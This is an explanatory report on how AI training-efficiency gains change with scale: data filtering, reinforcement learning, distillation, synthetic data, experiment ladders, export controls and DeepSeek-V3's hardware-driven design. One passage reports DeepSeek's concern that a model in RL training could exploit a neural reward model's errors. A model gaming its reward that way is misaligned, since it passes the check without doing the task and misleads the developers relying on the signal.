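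Model size matters because a large model can apparently learn from good text without much interference from bad text. Mohri and colleagues tested this by adding documents with their words in random order. The smallest model got worse, but a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with the scrambled documents than without them. The exception was the most extreme case, which added eight times as much scrambled text as there was in the original sample. In that case, the loss was still falling when training ended. Scrambled documents still carry some information because they show which words occur together.

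The compute needed for raw text to beat filtered text rises quickly as the supply of text grows. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample before raw text beat a moderately filtered version modeled on the RefinedWeb dataset. It needed about three passes over 2 billion tokens and ten over 10 billion. The compute needed therefore rose from about 4 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

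Mohri and colleagues extended the trend to the full 240 trillion tokens and estimated that raw text would win at about 10³⁰ FLOP, some 2,000 times the compute of today's largest runs. Their two methods of estimation gave about the same compute budget but imply very different models. One assumes four passes over the data, which at 10³⁰ FLOP means a model with about 170 trillion parameters. The other assumes 600 tokens per parameter, which means about 17 trillion parameters and 40 passes, so the agreement on compute is less reassuring than it seems. The estimate also extends the trend to a pool of text 24,000 times larger than the biggest one they tested.

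Filtering still helps in any run that a laboratory could carry out now. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion tokens did clearly better with filtered text than with a random selection. Mohri and colleagues also expect filtering to remain important whenever compute is the bottleneck. Their experiments did not include mixture-of-experts models or the later stages of training, either of which could be more sensitive to bad data.

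The best filter becomes looser as compute grows. Goyal and colleagues argued this in 2024 for models that combine images and text, and proposed a formula for choosing the filter from the compute budget. RefinedWeb's rules keep about 13 percent of the archive, or 31 trillion tokens, so the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need little more than one pass over them. A laboratory that tuned a stricter filter in small runs could therefore loosen it for larger runs and recover some of the lost benefit.

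### The four families compared

The FLOP figures in the table are estimates based on parameters and training tokens.

| Method | How the gain changes with scale | Largest direct comparison | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Grows, by roughly 15 to 25 percent per tenfold increase in compute | 17.5 billion parameters (0.85 billion active) against a dense 6.1 billion, on 1 trillion tokens; up to 4 × 10²² FLOP | Fairly strong on direction, weak on size |
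| Muon and similar optimizers | Constant at about 1.4x, or shrinks to about 1.1x | 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters; about 10²¹ FLOP | Moderate, with directly conflicting results |
| Cheaper attention | Unclear; savings rise with text length, but some designs lose quality in larger models | 48 billion parameters (3 billion active), on 1.4 trillion tokens; about 3 × 10²² FLOP | Weak, mostly developers' reports on different designs |
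| Strict data filtering | Shrinks, and eventually becomes a loss | Up to 7 billion parameters, on samples of up to 10 billion tokens | Good on direction in small samples, weak on where the loss begins |

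## Reinforcement learning, distillation and synthetic data

Pre-training loss does not reflect most of what developers do after pre-training, when they train the model to solve math problems or write programs. It is also a poor guide to the value of data made for particular tasks. Whether the gains from this later training and data hold in larger runs therefore needs separate evidence.

### Learning from occasional success

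In reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem several times and a program checks the answers. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

If every attempt fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With 16 attempts, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 56 percent chance of at least one success. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, the chance is 1.6 percent, and at one in a million it is about 1 in 60,000. More attempts raise these chances, so there is no sharp cutoff, but learning takes a great deal of compute when the success rate is very low.

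*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four training methods on a task that the base model never solved. None earned any reward, though two ran about five times as long as the others. In a setting where the base model started with a success rate of about 20 percent, every method tried there solved the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes a run that stayed at zero reward for 156 steps and began to improve only when the developers had the model start with easier problems.

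The threshold depends on the task and the reward, so it is not a fixed amount of training compute. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model learned to write programs in Dafny, a language whose software checks proofs of correctness. RL raised the model's average reward from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. The reward came in stages, which probably made early progress easier to reinforce.

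A weak base model can fail even when it earns rewards. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves, for a simplified setting, that such a model can get stuck on faulty reasoning that sometimes produces the right answer, because the rewards reinforce that reasoning.

A compute-constrained lab can therefore develop RL methods on small models if it chooses easy enough problems. If training fails on hard problems, though, the lab may not know whether the method or the model caused the failure. Anson Ho argued in his essay for Epoch AI that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2. Researchers could have had the idea at that scale, but they needed larger models to see whether it worked.

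### Longer pre-training and faster learning

Even above the threshold, a better base model seems to make RL more productive. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where they could control all the training data and check every move. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then ran RL on chess puzzles from 36 combinations of model size and pre-training length. The share of puzzles solved on the first try, R, roughly followed

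R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the pre-training loss, N the number of parameters and T the number of pre-training tokens. C_RL is the compute spent on RL, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The first term, f(L), is the score expected at the reference amount, and it was higher for models with lower pre-training loss. The second term matters for scale dependence because each tenfold increase in RL compute added g to the score, and g was larger for models pre-trained on more tokens.

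The best share of compute for RL also depended on the total budget. For the model with 20 million parameters, it rose from 5 percent at small budgets to 32 percent at large ones. Starting RL early from a weak model was not worthwhile. A math experiment with a billion-parameter language model, pre-trained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens, showed the same pattern in the level and speed of improvement.

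This is good evidence of growing returns to RL in small models, but it does not measure a compute-equivalent gain at frontier scale. Shen and colleagues also found that the slope flattened when strong models approached a perfect score on easy puzzles.

RL may also be limited by what the base model can already do. In the larger chess models, RL raised the share of puzzles solved on the first try but barely changed the share solved within 16 tries. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that after RL, models were often more accurate on the first try but solved fewer problems than the base model when both had 1,024 tries. On BoxNet, a planning task where the base model rarely succeeded, RL improved both measures, and the share solved within 1,024 tries rose from 34 to 51 percent.

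They also compared the solution methods a 14-billion-parameter model used before and after RL. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7 percent of the answers after RL used a method that had not appeared in the base model's 16 attempts. Those methods may have been rare before RL rather than absent.

A result on one base model may not transfer to another, whatever their sizes. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 math problems. Both improved at math, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. This is part of why Forethought considers a clean test of scale dependence difficult. RL comes after several other stages of training, each of which can affect the result. Its main benefit may also be on unfamiliar tasks, and researchers have no agreed way to measure performance on those.

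### Ceilings and speed

The largest public study of how RL methods scale is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on math problems. They set aside 1,000 problems and had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 training steps. They then fitted this curve to the success rate:

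R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on RL, R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling that the method approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed for half the total improvement, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

If two methods have the same R₀, A and B, the better one has a constant gain, equal to the ratio of their C_mid values. If their ceilings differ, the gain grows with the target. Suppose both methods start at a success rate of 0.20 and have the same C_mid and a B of 2, but one has a ceiling of 0.52 and the other 0.61. The second method's gain is 1.3x at a success rate of 0.40, 2.3x at 0.50 and 4.4x at 0.515. Above 0.52 the gain has no finite value, because the first method can't reach those success rates with any amount of compute.

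Those two ceilings come from a real comparison, in which raising the numerical precision of the model's final layer to 32 bits increased the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The table lists this and other choices that Khatri and colleagues tested.

| Choice | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Generating answers continuously while training proceeds | Little | Much faster |
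| 32-bit precision in the final layer | Higher with the basic recipe, little change with the full one | No clear benefit in the first test |
| A newer loss function, CISPO, instead of DAPO | Higher with the basic recipe, about the same with the full one | Faster |
| Longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger batches | Higher | Slower at first |
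| A larger mixture-of-experts model | Much higher | Beat the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its RL compute |

The precision and loss-function results depend on how the team tested them. The team first changed one part of a basic recipe at a time, in short runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. It then combined the best parts into a recipe called ScaleRL and removed them one by one in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of these longer runs had about the same performance ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they approached it. A part that fixes a serious weakness in one recipe may do little in another that has other safeguards. The precision fix still helped the larger mixture-of-experts model, so testing only the smaller model would have understated its benefit.

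Small batches and short answers gave higher scores early in training, but larger batches and longer answers did better as training continued. A laboratory that stopped early because it had little compute would therefore choose the wrong settings for a longer run.

Khatri and colleagues propose fitting the curve to early results and extending it. They used the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run to predict its performance up to 100,000, and the prediction was quite close. That is only a doubling of compute, and the prediction depends on the assumed shape of the curve. A power law fitted to the same early data predicted a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score, while the actual run leveled off near 0.65.

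The 2026 work makes this method look less dependable for short runs. Shen and colleagues could not reliably estimate a ceiling from most of their runs, which ended before scores began to level off. Cheng and colleagues found that the accuracy of such forecasts varied with the training data and the subject of the test.

However, a lab does not always need to forecast far ahead. DeepSeek used about 100,000 H800 GPU-hours on RL for R1-Zero, R1's experimental predecessor, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75 percent of the model's pre-training compute. When RL runs are that small, even a compute-constrained lab could test a method at close to full length. This gets harder as RL compute grows, and OpenAI's rose more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

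### What early reasoning models were worth

Epoch AI's *quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* measured the benefit of reasoning training in terms of pre-training compute. It used the relationship between benchmark scores and pre-training compute for OpenAI's ordinary GPT models to estimate how much more pre-training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, its likely reasoning counterpart. The estimate was about 9x on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Across three science and math benchmarks, early reasoning models had gains equivalent to around 10x more pre-training compute, though reasoning training probably added less than 20 percent to their training compute.

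Some of the compute shifts from training to inference. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its extended-thinking mode multiplied that output by another 10 to 20. For the Claude models, Epoch AI attributed about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale to reasoning training and half to longer thinking, so if the total gain were 10x, each would account for about 3x. A developer that counts only training compute would attribute the whole gain to reasoning training.

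The estimate is rough, with values for Claude ranging from 1x to 100x, and it assumes that the paired models differ mainly in reasoning training. It also does not show whether the gain grows with scale, because it starts from models of one generation. The gains are probably largest in subjects such as math, where a program can easily check the answer. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about 10 percent of the benchmarks it examined.

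### Distillation and the teacher's compute

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT. It kept 97 percent of BERT's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters, and training it took about 3 percent of the compute used to train BERT.

Training DistilBERT took about 3% as much compute as training BERT, a gain of about 33x for nearly the same performance, but it required BERT as a teacher. If BERT took 100 units of compute, a laboratory starting with neither model would use 103 units to get a student slightly worse than its teacher. The laboratory would save compute if it trained several students from the same teacher. Ten students would bring the average to 13 units each, a gain of about 7.7x. A laboratory that uses somebody else's teacher leaves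 nearly all of the 100 units out of its own compute total.

The usual formula for effective compute fails for distillation at the frontier, because a model far more capable than any that exists would have no teacher to learn from. Multiplying a frontier laboratory's largest run by 33 would wrongly imply that distillation could produce such a model. In Ho's example for Epoch AI, if the largest model so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation makes it possible to reproduce that model's capabilities with less compute, but not to exceed them.

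Distillation helps a laboratory that is behind, but the gain probably shrinks as the laboratory's own compute grows. A student model trained with 3 percent of the teacher's compute can gain a lot from the teacher's outputs. Once the laboratory has enough compute for a run as large as the teacher's, training on those outputs helps much less. More chips would then help mainly through the laboratory's other methods, unless a stronger teacher became available.

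A small model can gain much more from distillation, which trains it to copy a large model's reasoning, than from RL. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes results from DeepSeek's R1 report, which compared the two methods on models with 32 billion parameters. The distilled model solved 72.6 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a US high-school math competition, while the model trained directly with RL solved 47.0 percent. The comparison favors distillation if it leaves out the compute used to train the large model.

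### Data from a laboratory's own models

A laboratory can also use its own models to write training data. Whether this produces a model more capable than its existing ones depends largely on what the laboratory adds to their outputs. A student model that only imitates an equally capable teacher has little new to learn. But if the teacher solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a program can find the correct attempt and the laboratory can train on that alone. The check adds information that a typical answer lacks.

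DeepSeek used this approach for R1. It first trained R1-Zero from the DeepSeek-V3 base model, using RL but no worked examples of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the final model was trained, first on thousands of example conversations and then with RL. DeepSeek then generated answers, kept the good ones, and used them with other material for further training before a second round of RL.

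DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rewards from fixed rules for accuracy and format. According to the R1 report, as quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, DeepSeek avoided a neural reward model because the model being trained might learn to exploit the reward model's errors in large-scale RL. A reward model that seems adequate in a short run could therefore become harmful in a longer one.

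Gains from data that a laboratory generates and checks itself can keep growing with its compute, because a better model can solve harder problems and supply better examples. The compute used to produce this data is easy to overlook. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek-V3 was partly distilled from an early version of R1 built on an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5. The 2.788 million H800 hours quoted for V3 cover its own training but not the compute used to create that early R1. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI did the same, partly distilling o3 from GPT-4.5.

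It is harder to establish how much Chinese laboratories have relied on American models. Ho thought it was easier to understand how DeepSeek approached o1's performance so quickly if it had used a lot of distillation, but he also cited the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that distillation does not explain all of China's catch-up. DeepSeek says R1-Zero developed its reasoning through RL alone, but that describes only the RL stage, not what the base model had already learned from text written by other models.

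### Whether most progress is progress in data

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that better data accounts for most of the measured progress in AI software. Ho writes in a summary for Epoch AI that developers have moved from raw web text to carefully processed and often synthetic data, aimed at the tasks they want models to perform. Millidge cites Microsoft's Phi models as one example of what synthetic data can do for small models. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data and on the practice environments used for RL, and Surge AI, which supplies training data, has had revenue of more than $1 billion.

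Ho has reservations because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress. His own 2024 analysis attributed most progress to better use of data rather than parameters, but he considers this weak evidence because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, cites a compute gain of more than 10x on HellaSwag that involved neither distillation nor synthetic data, so a gain that large may not require a stronger teacher.

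Hans Gundlach, first author of the MIT experiments, partly disagrees with Millidge. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag using fewer than 30 billion tokens of educational web text, compared with an estimated 100 billion for the original, suggesting a threefold to fourfold gain. For the smallest GPT-2, the apparent gain was about tenfold. But OpenAI had probably trained GPT-2 on many passes over a small dataset, and Karpathy's runs divided compute between parameters and text more efficiently. Gundlach guesses that better text alone, with dataset size held fixed, produced only a twofold to fourfold gain, and that much of the rest came from using data better.

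HellaSwag scores may also overstate the improvement if educational text resembles the test's questions. Gundlach is more sympathetic to Millidge's view for specialized tests such as FrontierMath, where developers can collect or generate exactly the material a model needs.

The saving from better data also changes unevenly as runs grow. In training curves for the FineWeb datasets, Gundlach sees a large saving at first, then a roughly fixed saving in tokens, and later a growing one. A fixed saving gives a smaller efficiency multiple as runs grow. Saving 10 billion tokens halves a run of 20 billion but shortens a run of 10 trillion by only 0.1%.

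## Whether small experiments can find what works at large scale

A lab can copy a published method without paying for the experiments behind it, so the lab that discovers a method may not be the one that profits most. Suppose a lab limited to runs of 10²⁴ FLOP discovers a method that gives a twofold gain at that size and a fourfold gain at 10²⁶ FLOP. Once it publishes the method, a rival that trains at 10²⁶ FLOP gets twice the benefit. Conversely, a lab with few chips can copy methods from larger labs that it could never have discovered itself.

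The argument that a shortage of chips limits discovery has three steps:

1. The largest efficiency gains grow with training compute.
2. Small experiments therefore show only part of these gains, or none.
3. Laboratories without large clusters will therefore overlook the most valuable methods, or test them and wrongly reject them.

For the period up to 2023, the MIT experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support the claim that the largest gains grow with scale. But a growing gain can already be large in a small run. On their curves, an LSTM needs about 15 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP. The Ant Group formula gives a mixture of experts a gain of 2.9x at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Chinchilla's way of dividing compute, by contrast, has no advantage over Kaplan's at 10¹⁹ FLOP. A small test is likely to miss a growing gain only if the gain is close to or below 1x at that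 size.

### Tests on small versions of GPT-2

*LLM-e Guess* (Foley, Guo and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, sorts seven well-known methods into two classes. Compute-independent methods give similar gains at low and high compute. Compute-dependent methods help a lot at high compute, but at low compute they help little or can even do harm. The paper classifies the transformer, mixture of experts, sparse attention and multi-query attention as compute-dependent.

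They estimated most of the gains from results in the original papers. They put the transformer's gain at 10x to 50x, based on machine translation results. One transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP did at least as well as an older design that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹, and a larger one trained with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP roughly matched a system that took 1.2 × 10²¹. Both transformer runs were small. A single H100 at 40 percent utilization could complete the larger one in about 16 hours. The evidence for the biggest gain on their list therefore conflicts with their statement that the transformer's advantages emerge only in much larger models.

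They also trained scaled-down versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Three changes classed as compute-independent together gave a gain of 3.48x in the smaller model but only 1.80x in the larger one. The changes were layer normalization (which rescales values inside the network), rotary position encoding, and FlashAttention (which calculates attention with fewer reads and writes to the chip's memory). The gain nearly halved when model size roughly doubled, so it seems to depend on compute. But two small models cannot establish a trend, and these were not always trained until they stopped improving.

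Among the compute-dependent methods, the team properly tested only multi-query attention. Mixture of experts was impractical in such small models, and the team could not get a reliable result for sparse attention. Multi-query attention gave no training gain, with values of 0.67x in the smaller model and 0.93x in the larger.

Henry Josephson, who worked on the paper, wrote in a guest essay for Epoch AI that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. He attributed perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain to compute-dependent methods, and he expected export controls to slow progress by making such methods harder to discover.

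### Where the largest advances first appeared

A commenter on Josephson's essay for Epoch AI replied that the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention all came from tiny experiments. The final runs in the original papers used around 10¹⁹ FLOP, about seven orders of magnitude less than the largest training runs of 2025. The commenter guessed that the researchers had first seen the benefits in runs 5 to 100 times smaller still.

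The commenter also objected to the test of multi-query attention, because the method is not meant to lower the loss. When a transformer generates text, each attention head normally reads its own stored data about every earlier token. Multi-query attention makes the heads share one set of this data, so the chip has much less to read. Foley and colleagues measured only training. Their paper cites a 12-fold speedup in text generation, from 46 to 3.8 microseconds per token, but that figure comes from the method's original 2019 paper, which tested mainly small models. So the benefit was measurable at small scale, although fewer people may have cared about it then.

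These three methods are not a representative sample, as the commenter acknowledged. Large single advances are probably easier to notice, so researchers tend to find them earlier and with less compute. Bigger experiments probably also contributed to the versions in today's models.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) covers a broader sample of 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used for Llama 3 or DeepSeek used for V3. For each, Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, added up the compute for all the experiments in the original paper and, where possible, the arithmetic speed of the hardware. The table lists some of his figures beside the gains that Foley and colleagues estimated.

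| Method | Class according to Foley and colleagues | Their estimate of the gain | Compute used to develop it, according to Barnett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Compute-dependent | 10x to 50x | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Mixture of experts | Compute-dependent | 7x to 11x | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP for DeepSeek's version |
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 1x in training, 12x in generating text | 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for a later variant, grouped-query attention |
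| Rotary position encoding | Compute-independent | 1.7x | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| FlashAttention | Compute-independent | 2x to 4x in speed | 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

The transformer has the largest gain in the table and took the least compute to develop. Its inventors trained every model in their paper on one machine with eight chips, which had a combined rated speed less than a tenth of a single H100's. Evidently, how much a method's gain grows with scale does not reliably predict how much compute it takes to discover.

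The Chinchilla rule for splitting compute between model size and training data is better evidence that discovery needs scale. Barnett estimates that the experiments behind it used about 10²³ FLOP, roughly 2,600 times as much as those behind the transformer. Kaplan's team had earlier got the split wrong using smaller models, although more careful small experiments might have avoided some of the error.

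### What would have been possible under a cap

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations researchers could have developed under a limit on compute. About half used no more compute than training GPT-2 did. A limit on hardware equal to eight H100s would also have allowed about half. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

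A cap of 10²¹ FLOP, roughly GPT-2's level, would allow 18 of the 36 innovations, and these are generally older than the other 18. Nine of the allowed innovations used almost no compute, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and could be tested without a full training run. None of the eight innovations from 2024 would fit under the cap, and seven used more than 6 × 10²² FLOP. The result for eight H100s has a similar weakness, because Barnett has no hardware figures for 13 of the innovations, including all eight from 2024.

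Excluding innovations that took almost no compute, the compute used rose about 2.5-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Hardware capacity rose about 2.1-fold a year, and computing power per dollar only about 1.3-fold. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s.

Barnett's figures show how much compute researchers used, and they may have used more simply because they had more. Under a cap, they would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier. The figures also leave out failed ideas, preliminary work and most later tests at larger scale, so finding these methods took more compute than his catalogue shows.

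Some methods need many chips but little training to test. ZeRO, which splits the data a model keeps in memory during training across many chips so that each needs less memory, used a negligible number of operations but ran on hardware equal to about 50 H100s. The largest system in the catalogue, equal to about 480 H100s, was used for a method that combines several forms of parallel training. A lab with one fast chip and a lot of time could not have tested either method properly.

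These requirements are still modest for a large Chinese developer. High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s have the same combined peak speed as about 3,100 H100s. At 40 percent utilization, they could run the most compute-intensive set of experiments in Barnett's catalogue, at 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, in under four days. If only one such project in twenty succeeded, each success would take about ten weeks of the whole cluster's time. DeepSeek could have done that occasionally, but only by giving up a lot of other research and training.

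### Predicting a large run from small ones

The commenter's main point was that developers can find a method in small experiments even if it is worth far more at large scale, provided its gain changes predictably with scale. Developers try to predict this with a ladder of runs. They train the same design at several sizes, each with perhaps three or ten times the compute of the last, then fit a curve to the results and extend it.

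Suppose a new design has a gain of 0.50 at 10¹⁸ FLOP, 0.63 at 10¹⁹ and 0.79 at 10²⁰. It does worse than the old design at all three scales, but its gain rises 1.26-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. If that trend continues, the gain will reach 2 at 10²⁴ FLOP. Researchers who ran only one of these tests would have rejected the design, but all three together would show the trend, using about a ten-thousandth of the compute of a 10²⁴ FLOP run.

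The forecast is sensitive to small errors, though. If each measured gain could be off by 10 percent, the predicted gain at 10²⁴ FLOP could be between 1.2 and 3.3. With a scaling exponent of 0.1, a 10 percent error in a measured gain corresponds to a difference of only about 1 percent in reducible loss, which could come from ordinary variation between training runs or slightly better tuning of one design.

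Tuning is a particular problem because trying many settings takes little compute for a small model and a great deal for a large one. Developers therefore use rules such as μP to adjust settings found on small models for use on large ones (hyperparameter transfer). Without good rules, a ladder may measure how well each design's settings carry over instead of how good the design is. This may explain the conflicting results on Muon.

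OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with about a thousandth of the compute, as another commenter on the essay pointed out. More recently, Marin, an open project for developing language models, published a forecast before training began. The planned model was a mixture of experts with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, trained using 10²³ FLOP. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team predicted a loss of 2.252 and that the finished model's loss was lower.

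Both forecasts were for a single recipe that its developers had already chosen. Choosing between two recipes is harder, because the difference between their losses may be smaller than the error in either forecast. An accurate forecast of loss also does not guarantee that a model will reason well. A ladder does not help with a method that has no effect below some threshold scale.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described a similar process in a February 2025 interview that Foley and colleagues quote. Researchers try many ideas at small scale, move those that seem to work to medium scale, and then take the survivors to larger experiments. The first round of this procedure, if followed strictly, would eliminate the design with gains of 0.50, 0.63 and 0.79, however many chips the lab owned. To keep that design, the lab would have to consider the trend in its gains as well as the score.

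Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up AI research, argued that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress had not slowed even though the world could run fewer experiments at frontier scale. Josephson replied that he thinks large labs still have an advantage, because even their small experiments now run on dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is probably enough to reveal many compute-dependent gains. Academic groups rarely have that much hardware, but a developer with thousands of chips does, even if those chips are a generation old.

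### Ideas that stop working in larger runs

Small experiments can also make a bad idea look good. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Paino is speaking from experience with a very large run, but the quote does not include a failure rate. The argument about discovery concerns the opposite mistake, in which a lab rejects a method that would have worked.

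The NanoGPT speedrun shows how little compute people now need to find candidate improvements. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a review of recent changes, gives the record as 2 minutes and 20 seconds. A run of that length on eight H100s at 40 percent utilization uses about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The review ranks the changes by how widely they might apply and warns that not all of them will work at larger scales. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted four recent contributions to the contest that were credited to AI agents. As such searches get easier, a larger share of research effort will go into testing which results hold in a larger model.

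Some failures appear only in large models, as MiniMax found with its hybrid attention, and checking for them takes up much more of a small compute budget. Suppose a convincing test takes 10²³ FLOP. That is 0.1 percent of the largest run at a lab that can train with 10²⁶ FLOP, but 10 percent at a lab limited to 10²⁴ FLOP. The smaller lab can therefore check only a few ideas and has to rely on judgement for the rest.

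However, a compute-constrained lab first needs methods that work at 10²⁴ FLOP, and its smaller experiments are closer to that scale than to 10²⁶. Not knowing how methods behave at 10²⁶ FLOP becomes a problem when the lab gets more chips, because it then has to find out which of its methods still work and which rejected ideas deserve another test.

### How much less compute slows research

The commenter who disputed Josephson's history agreed that export controls would slow research if they succeeded in limiting compute. The commenter guessed that a lab with the same researchers and a fifth of the compute would make algorithmic progress about half as fast. The guess is based on a Cobb–Douglas function, which economists use for inputs that can partly replace one another:

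rate of progress ∝ (speed of researchers)^0.5 × (compute)^0.5

With a fifth of the compute, the rate falls by a factor of 5^0.5, or about 2.2. The commenter derived an exponent of 0.43 for compute from survey numbers behind the forecast *AI 2027*, which gives a factor of 2.

By the same formula, researchers would have to work five times as fast to compensate for the missing compute. Hiring more people would help less, since people working in parallel get in each other's way or duplicate work. The commenter allowed for this with a second exponent of 0.5, which implies that the lab would need 25 times as many researchers. If AI systems did all the research, losing four fifths of the compute would slow research more, by about 3.5x in the commenter's estimate, because the same chips would run both the AI researchers and their experiments.

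These exponents are guesses, and the formula depends only on total compute, so one experiment of 10²³ FLOP counts the same as a thousand experiments of 10²⁰ FLOP. That is reasonable for a method whose gain is constant or changes smoothly with scale. But if a method shows no benefit below 10²² FLOP, none of the thousand small experiments will reveal it, and a lab that lacks the compute for a larger one will make no progress towards it.

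AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* were unsure how far running many small experiments could replace running large ones. They discussed ways to get more from the same compute, such as removing subtle bugs, watching experiments closely and stopping bad ones early. Some expected these methods to help little, and others expected them to help a great deal. The savings would probably be greater for small experiments than for large ones, because developers already remove most bugs before they start a large run.

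More compute per experiment can also make up for a lack of skill. In its essay on scale-dependent algorithms, Forethought points out that a new method usually has to beat a well-tuned old one, which is easier when the new method's gain is larger. It imagines that nobody had discovered the transformer before 2026. Even a terrible first version might then be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a good version, and the gain would be impossible to miss. In a small run, the same terrible version might lose to the LSTM.

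Anyone can verify a constant gain in a small run, because it is the same at every scale, but large labs may still have an advantage in finding such gains. Foley and colleagues expect automated searches to be especially good at finding them, and a lab with more chips can try more ideas at once. A lab with fewer chips could run any single small experiment as well as a larger rival and still discover fewer methods over a year.

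## How DeepSeek fitted its training to bandwidth-capped chips

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-documented case of a strong model trained on chips whose capabilities were reduced to meet export controls. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s and described the run in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the company, explains how the H800's limits shaped the design.

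### Traffic inside and between servers

Each of DeepSeek's servers holds eight H800s, which exchange data with each other over NVLink, Nvidia's short-range connection. Data travels between servers over InfiniBand, a network with its own cards, cables and switches.

Nvidia slowed NVLink but not InfiniBand in the export version. Zhao and colleagues give the H800's NVLink bandwidth as 400 gigabytes per second (GB/s), compared with 900 for the H100. That is 200 GB/s in each direction, of which about 160 is achievable. Every chip also has an InfiniBand card rated at 50 GB/s, or about 40 in practice. Nvidia's own H100 servers have the same number of these cards at the same speed, although Zhao and colleagues describe the H800's cards as compensation for its slower NVLink. Even with slower NVLink, an H800 can send data to a chip in its own server about four times as fast as to a chip in another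 server.

A mixture of experts uses both kinds of link heavily. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, the router picks eight of 256 experts for each token, and one further expert processes every token. DeepSeek spread each layer's 256 experts over 64 chips in eight servers, four to a chip. The chip that holds a token sends it, as a list of 7,168 numbers, to the chips with the chosen experts, a step called dispatch. Those chips run the experts and send back the results, which are summed in a step called combine. The same exchange happens in reverse when the chips calculate gradients.

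DeepSeek estimated that this communication would take about as long as the computation. If the chips did one and then the other, they would compute only about half the time.

### At most four servers per token

DeepSeek reduced InfiniBand traffic in two ways. If several of a token's experts are in the same server, the token crosses InfiniBand once and the receiving chip forwards copies over NVLink. On the way back, the server adds up its experts' results and sends only the sum over InfiniBand. InfiniBand traffic therefore depends on how many servers a token is sent to, not on how many experts it uses.

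The router also limits each token to four servers. It scores all 256 experts, adds up the two highest scores in each server, and keeps the four servers with the largest sums. It then picks the eight highest-scoring experts from those servers.

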